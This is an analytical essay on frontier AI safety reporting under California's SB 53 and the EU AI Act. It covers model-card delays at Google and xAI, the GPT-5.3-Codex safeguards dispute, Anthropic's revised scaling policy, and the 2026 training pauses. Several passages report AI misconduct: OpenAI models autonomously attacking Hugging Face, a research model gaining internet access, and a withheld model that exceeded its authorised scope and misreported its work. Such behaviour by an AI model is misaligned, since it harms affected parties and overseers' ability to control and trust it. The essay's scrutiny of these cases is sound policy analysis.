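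SB 53 settles some questions that the voluntary commitments left open. It sets a deadline and defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, except when the primary purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. Google might have relied on that exception for the "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it would have had trouble arguing that a free product for hundreds of millions of people was mainly for evaluation.

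The law leaves the choice of tests to the company. Each large developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without real human oversight, or a model that escapes human control. A developer could leave bias, self-harm and everyday dishonesty out of its framework and still comply.

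Companies may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to publish nothing. If they remove anything, they must describe what kind of information it was and why they removed it, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. That maximum equals about 20 minutes of the rent that SpaceXAI reportedly collects from Google and Anthropic. Only large developers can be fined, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a long delay might count as one or several.

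### The European duties and other state laws

The EU's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Its strictest duties cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, says the Act requires frontier developers to have a safety framework.

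The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later, on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google, 3% would be billions of dollars, so the European penalty, unlike the Californian one in most cases, could exceed the cost of delaying a launch.

A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by following the EU's code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it, but the Act still applies to both. xAI's choice is consistent with its lawsuit over California's training-data law, in which it objects to revealing how it builds its models but not to publishing safety scores.

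Under the safety chapter of the EU's code, a company sends its report on a model to the EU's AI Office, but it has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A developer could therefore comply without publishing a safety report.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

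### Reporting before and after each date

The next table sorts the reporting lags at Google and xAI by the rules in force when each model came out.

| Period of release | Rules in force | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2025 | no general duty to publish safety reports | 22 days (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 42 days (Grok 4) |
| 2 August to 31 December 2025 | EU duties, no fines yet | none (Gemini 3 Pro) | probably short (Grok 4 Fast) |
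| 1 January to 1 August 2026 | EU duties and SB 53 | none (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38 to 65 days (Grok 4.20, if the beta counts); 6 days (Grok 4.5) |
| From 2 August 2026 | EU duties with fines, and SB 53 | none (Gemini 3.8 Flash); up to 13 days (Gemini 4 Argon) | none (Grok 4.6) |

SB 53 is not a simple explanation for Google's improvement, because Google published the Gemini 3 Pro card by the end of launch day in November 2025, six weeks before the law took effect. But California's governor had signed the law in September, so Google may have been preparing for it. OpenAI published a card with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, after the law took effect, though it had usually published cards with its models before any law required it.

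xAI's two longest established or suspected lags since Grok 4 both came after SB 53 took effect. The company could argue that the Grok 4.20 beta was mainly for evaluation. That argument isn't available for Grok 4.5, which was already on sale. If the model used more than 10^26 operations, as seems likely for a leading model in 2026, the card came six days later than California allows, unless SpaceXAI had posted the required information somewhere else.

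When a report is missing, outsiders can't easily tell whether the law required one, because transparency reports don't have to state how much computing a model took, and the developers that use the most computing tend not to disclose it.

Google released an updated Deep Think mode six weeks after SB 53 took effect, without publishing new risk evaluations. The law requires a report on a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

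### Criticism, law or neither?

We can't tell from the order of events alone why the lags became shorter. The EU duties may have prompted xAI to publish the Grok 4 card, which came out 18 days after they began. Public criticism may have too, since researchers at rival companies had been complaining since July. xAI may also have been waiting to finish its safety framework, which the card cites. According to Gallagher, the February 2025 version consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came out that August, six months past xAI's own deadline.

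EU law explains less about what xAI published on Grok 4 than the dates suggest. Developers have until August 2027 to make models comply if they were already on the European market when the rules took effect. If xAI was selling Grok 4 there in July 2025, it was therefore under no immediate legal pressure. The grace period did not cover the models it released later that year.

The Grok 4.5 card is better evidence of the EU's influence because it is dated the day the model went on sale in Europe. But the trade press had pointed out in the preceding days that the model had no card. The company may have been reacting to the press, the EU, California or all three.

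The clearest evidence that public criticism changes what developers publish is Google's conduct in April 2025, when neither law was in force. Google posted the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card after journalists asked about it, and added the dangerous-capability results after critics called the card thin. Google had already said that more information was coming, so the criticism may only have made it publish sooner. The parliamentarians' letter in August did get Google to name some outside testers.

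Reporting might also have improved without pressure. Critics pick out the worst releases, and the release after an unusually bad one is likely to be better. If a company failed to publish a card for one model in five, at random, it would still publish one for the next model 80% of the time. This may explain some of the recovery at Google and xAI.

The laws and the criticism are also related. In SB 53, the California Legislature found that some developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient". Poor reports so helped to produce both the law and the complaints, and it is unsurprising that the two arrived at about the same time.

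A fairer test would compare models just above the 10^26 threshold with those just below it, since public attention to both groups should be similar. Nobody can run this comparison while developers keep secret how much compute they use to train their models.

California, the EU and journalists did not pay for xAI's tests, so if pressure from any of them led the company to publish sooner, something other than an inability to pay had been holding it back. A first report costs more than later ones because the company has to set up its tests and decide what to include. xAI had done that work by August 2025, so lower costs may explain part of its later improvement. But the saving is at most a few weeks of staff time, which was never a serious expense for a company of its size.

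### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first well-known dispute under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which had a safety report from the start. OpenAI published the report, which it calls a system card, on 5 February 2026. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model deserved a "High" rating for hacking ability, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out.

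OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls for several protections when a model is rated High for cybersecurity, including safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model on a large scale inside the company. A misaligned model with strong hacking skills might, for example, switch off the software that monitors it or sabotage research.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The group argued that this broke the law as well as a promise, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework.

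OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It interprets the safeguards as necessary only if a model combines High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy.

OpenAI had anticipated the complaint in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and would clarify its intended meaning in future versions. It said it had instead been monitoring its employees' use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this did not prevent harm well enough to meet its own standard for a report on internal safeguards.

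Much of the argument depends on one table in OpenAI's framework. For a High rating in cybersecurity, the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the column on risks. In the next column, on safeguards, OpenAI attaches only one condition to the misalignment safeguards, large-scale internal deployment. Taken literally, the table supports the Midas Project's position.

A second table in the framework also supports reading the cybersecurity rule as covering models without long-range autonomy. In it, OpenAI says it will require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. The cybersecurity rule would add very little to this requirement if it also applied only to models with long-range autonomy.

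But OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The framework describes the safeguards as specific to particular risks, and the only cybersecurity risk it lists that involves a model escaping OpenAI's control is the one that mentions long-range autonomy. For a High rating in biology, the framework lists neither such a risk nor misalignment safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside post about the April 2025 version written long before the dispute, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High rating in cybersecurity, but adds "probably". On balance, the Midas Project's reading fits the words better, though OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it meant.

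A more serious problem with OpenAI's position is that the company had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. According to the system card, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release and found that it was still making new discoveries on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. People may have guided that work, so the finding does not prove long-range autonomy, but it shows that the question was open.

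OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High hacking ability, so it assumed that it did. It also could not properly measure the model's long-range autonomy, but in that case it concluded from weaker evidence that the model lacked it. As a result, OpenAI did not have to build the disputed safeguards before the launch.

The only official response known so far came from the California Attorney General's office, which told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. If the case went to court, a judge would have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant, and the company's good faith might not be a complete defense. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it doesn't excuse a failure to follow the company's own framework on the same grounds.

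The argument revived in July 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, reportedly working by themselves for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the attack clearly showed long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. He and other critics told Nolan that the models also seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston admitted that the definition of "Critical" was open to interpretation. OpenAI did not say whether the models met it and promised a technical report.

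The July attack shows that OpenAI had reason to settle the meaning of its rule quickly, though it doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, could do in February. In August OpenAI was still preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The safeguards may have been expensive, but clarifying the rule would have cost almost nothing. OpenAI could have changed one line before the launch, and SB 53 would then have required it to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. That would have been embarrassing, because under its critics' reading of the rule, OpenAI would have been openly loosening it just before releasing the first model to trigger it.

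### Writing a thinner framework

SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less in their safety frameworks, because it makes those frameworks enforceable. Anthropic had already written a separate, thinner document to satisfy the law. OpenAI (2026) did something similar on 28 May, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the EU's code. The company said its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

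A separate document written for regulators makes it easier for them to find the particular information that California and the EU ask for. But if only the new document is legally binding, a company could break a promise in the older one without breaking the law. Someone who made the Midas Project's complaint today would first have to show that the disputed safeguard appears in the binding document.

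### Who checks the reports?

The Attorney General does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 by mid-November 2026, though an undisclosed investigation could be under way. It is too early to judge European enforcement, because the Commission had gained the power to fine these developers only three and a half months earlier.

California has no routine way to discover violations of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state must rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The group wants stronger federal rules, but its description is consistent with the text of the law, which contains no audits or inspections. Anyone can easily notice a missing report, but a false statement about how a company tested its model is much harder to catch unless an employee comes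 forward. The law protects employees who work on severe risks when they report violations.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that SB 53 requires companies to disclose their intentions but not to show that their models are safe. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required audits and banned some deployments, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after the technology industry objected.

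Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to collect evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that regulating AI too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

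So far California has trusted developers more than it has checked their claims. The Carnegie report says that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models, and it leaves important questions, such as how detailed a safety framework should be, to the people who implement the law. Its contributors know the subject well, but some are no longer neutral. One has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports of serious incidents.

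The state will publish yearly anonymized summaries of serious incidents and whistleblowers' reports from January 2027. The law doesn't require anyone to count missing or late safety reports, though that count would be the most direct measure of whether the law works.

Companies may also doubt that the law will last, which would give them less reason to fear a fine. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law's effects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

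OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to extend the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor their models for dangerous behavior during training and testing, before public release. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI did not need a law to monitor its own models, so its request makes most sense as an attempt to bind other companies.

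On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that go further. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Newsom had already signed bills to create a framework for independent verification organizations and a register of AI auditors. If the legislature adopts the recommendations, a developer could no longer comply by describing tests it chose itself. Its direct costs would also rise, because outside testing takes far more money and time than writing up results it already has.

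## Does the argument hold for costly measures and for poorer developers?

Google and xAI could easily afford the safety measure at issue in the cases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, so cost is probably not why they released the models without it. But the measure is one of the cheapest, and people cite these cases precisely because both companies are rich. The cases therefore don't show whether cost stops poorer developers from taking the same measure, or whether rich developers would pay for much more expensive ones.

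The next table gives an example of each combination of measure and developer.

| | Rich developer | Poorer developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap measure** | Google or xAI publishes a safety report at launch | a start-up publishes its first safety report |
| **Costly measure** | OpenAI or Anthropic stops training a leading model for weeks | a start-up runs a laboratory trial of biological risk |

Both cases involve cheap measures at rich developers (the top left cell), so they give no direct evidence about the other three cells. Of those, costly measures at rich developers probably matter most, because rich developers build the most capable models.

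### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework used to commit the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025), so Anthropic would have had to wait if the safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic dropped this promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

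Anthropic's announcement (2026) is good evidence that cost matters for expensive measures. The company kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which it wrote it had been able to introduce "at reasonable costs". It turned some stronger measures into recommendations, including security good enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

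More money would not necessarily buy the strongest measures. Protection against the most capable government hackers, for example, is limited mainly by technology. In a report cited by Anthropic, the research organization RAND describes such protection as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

The old pledge was also less firm than it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote contained an escape clause, which in the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic later broadened it to say that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent ones. Karnofsky acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise. The new policy therefore changed what Anthropic promises by default,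 from strong safeguards unless its competitors fall short to weaker ones unless its competitors do better or it has a clear lead.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving future models that could do the work of large teams of top researchers. The first is when it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither condition depends on Anthropic's finances, so a grant would not restore the old pledge, though a law binding its competitors might.

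Anthropic has an interest in blaming competition for its decision. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, though Zvi accepts that competitive pressure was part of the reason. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They expected that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

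Competition also doesn't explain everything missing from the new policy. Williams and Freund, who came to view the update fairly favorably on balance, suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. They describe such commitments as relatively cheap.

### The delays of 2026

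If competition made every delay unaffordable, rich developers would never accept one. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted several.

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before paused part of its AI development over safety concerns.

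OpenAI did not publish the total bill, but it wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. If running those models cost $1 billion a year, monitoring them would cost $200 million, more than 250 times the $777,000 for tests and a report in the earlier example. Monitoring also costs more as the company runs its models more, whereas a safety report costs about the same however many people use the model.

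OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

On 28 September OpenAI also announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. KBC said it was rare for a major developer to pull a new release over safety.

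OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), 50 days after it withheld the earlier one. On the assumptions in the earlier example, a 50-day delay would cost about $34 million. OpenAI may have lost less, because customers could still pay for GPT-6 Astra, or more, if some switched to a competitor. It also had a commercial reason to withhold the earlier version, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its permissions or misreports its work.

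Anthropic announced the most recent delay on 30 November. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company postponed its next leading model's pre-training, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. If each costs $500,000 a year, that is over $50 million a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident prompted the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

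Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

A company can accept a six-week delay more easily than a promise to wait for as long as necessary, so Anthropic's delay is not necessarily inconsistent with what it argued in February. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) made clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. OpenAI had also slowed down by November, so Anthropic probably lost less of its competitive position than it would have in February. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, which may have made the delay easier to accept.

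The safeguards OpenAI adopted had not become cheaper. Before July, it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover all training that involved tools. It extended the monitoring after the attack, despite the computing this would take, most likely because it now expected more harm to others and to itself without it. A rich developer may therefore reject an expensive safeguard while a danger seems remote, but accept the expense once the danger seems close.

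Competitors' behavior still matters. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that companies and countries needed tools to coordinate the pace of development. Amodei wants laws that would block the training or release of models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards. Either measure would put a company that delays at less of a disadvantage, because its competitors would have to wait too.

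These delays show that the companies were willing to lose time, but not whether they used it well. On 22 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

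### What smaller developers can afford

Good evidence on poorer developers is scarce because rankings and press reports mostly cover large companies, and small developers seldom publish what they spend on safety. But some earlier figures give an idea of what they could afford.

For a hypothetical start-up with ten employees and a budget of $6 million a year, the $777,000 program of tests and reporting would take about 13% of the budget and occupy the entire staff for six weeks.

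A smaller program may be enough for a first report. Running the eleven automated tests in the Grok 4 card on one version of a model would cost at most about $31,000, using the same high price per test as before. If the start-up had to set up every test itself, at a week each, one person would need eleven weeks. Two employees could write a short card in two weeks. Setting up the tests and writing the card would be a burden for such a small team, but would take only about 3% of the staff's time in a year.

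Most start-ups could not afford the costly measures. The trial of biological risk in the earlier illustration would cost $200,000 in pay alone, and the start-up, which employs ten people, could not assign 100 to safety. In the bottom right cell of the table, a lack of money probably does prevent developers from taking these measures, though the evidence is arithmetic rather than a documented case.

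Some smaller companies report well. Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google and Meta, but both did better on the Stanford index's risk indicators. They are established businesses with corporate customers, though, so they don't show what a team of ten can do. Mistral, which is also much smaller than the American giants, met none of those indicators. Small developers, like large ones, seem to differ a good deal in how much they choose to disclose.

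Chae and colleagues' study of open-weight models supports this, although they did not measure the developers' budgets. When they grouped model cards by the similarity of their text, cards from the same developer tended to end up in the same group.

Only 106 of the 500 model cards mentioned an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with a developer's model. Alibaba, one of the richest developers in the study, has such a policy for its Qwen models but did not refer to it in their cards or licenses. Those models accounted for 96 of the cards, or 19.2% of the sample. This is another example of a rich company skipping an inexpensive step, since adding a link to each card would take a few minutes.

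Poor reporting by a large developer can also raise costs for small ones. Many open-weight models build on an earlier model or are trained on its output, and Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose these connections in a standard form. A start-up that adapts such a model can't tell which of the model's safety behaviors come from the earlier one. It then has to use its much smaller budget to test for what the first developer may already know.

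### Are Chinese developers too poor to report?

SemiAnalysis found very few published safety results for models from nine leading Chinese developers. The Indian Express lists the nine, which range from large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to younger ones such as Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun. A shortage of money or staff might explain some of the missing results at the younger companies, but not at the large ones.

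In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Z.ai and the much larger Alibaba Cloud had almost identical scores. If money were the main obstacle, large companies should do clearly better than younger ones. This is only one pair of companies, and the scores cover more than safety reports, but the comparison gives no sign that Alibaba's wealth led to better safety practices.

The lack of a legal duty is a better explanation. The risks listed in China's AI Safety Governance Framework include models that deceive evaluators, hide their capabilities or bypass safety controls. Chinese developers therefore have official guidance about these risks but, according to SemiAnalysis, no legal duty to publish tests for them. Western developers were in a similar position before August 2025, and some published reports anyway, so the lack of a law can't be the whole explanation. Customers' expectations and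 competitors' habits may matter too.

### The case for making safety cheaper

Lower costs would help developers that want to test their models but lack the money or staff. For the start-up above, ready-made tests could save up to eleven weeks of work. Faster tests would also shorten launch delays for rich developers.

Some promises also depend directly on cost. Anthropic has committed to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower effort or cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do this. If OpenAI's monitoring needed only 2% of the computing it covers, rather than 20%, the condition in Anthropic's promise would be easier to meet, and other companies would have less reason to refuse similar monitoring. OpenAI could also afford to monitor more of its work.

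Cheaper measures would also weaken the excuse that safety is too expensive. Lawmakers often exempt smaller developers from strict rules, and Anthropic recommends sparing them "unnecessary compliance burden". If a basic set of tests cost a few thousand dollars and took a day to run, it would be much harder to argue that a start-up should be exempt.

The best reply is that lowering the cost of a step won't persuade a company that skips it when it is already nearly free. Writing a seven-page card costs about $38,000 on the earlier estimate, so even a full subsidy would have saved Google or xAI almost nothing. Subsidizing the three-sentence honesty instruction that xAI left out of Grok 4 Fast would also have saved it almost nothing. Neither company cited cost as its reason. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, and xAI gave no reason for Grok 4's missing report.

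Making quick tests cheaper may not help much either. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly and easily, so those tests no longer show whether the risk is low or high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A faster laboratory trial might solve this problem.

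The reply is convincing for companies that behave as Google and xAI did in 2025, but it doesn't apply to a developer that is willing to report but short of staff. At $38,000 each, $1 million would pay for 26 reports. Giving the money to the richest developers would probably change little, because they could have paid for the reports themselves. It would do more good if spent on shared tests that small developers could run without setting them up, or on research into cheaper monitoring and faster trials.
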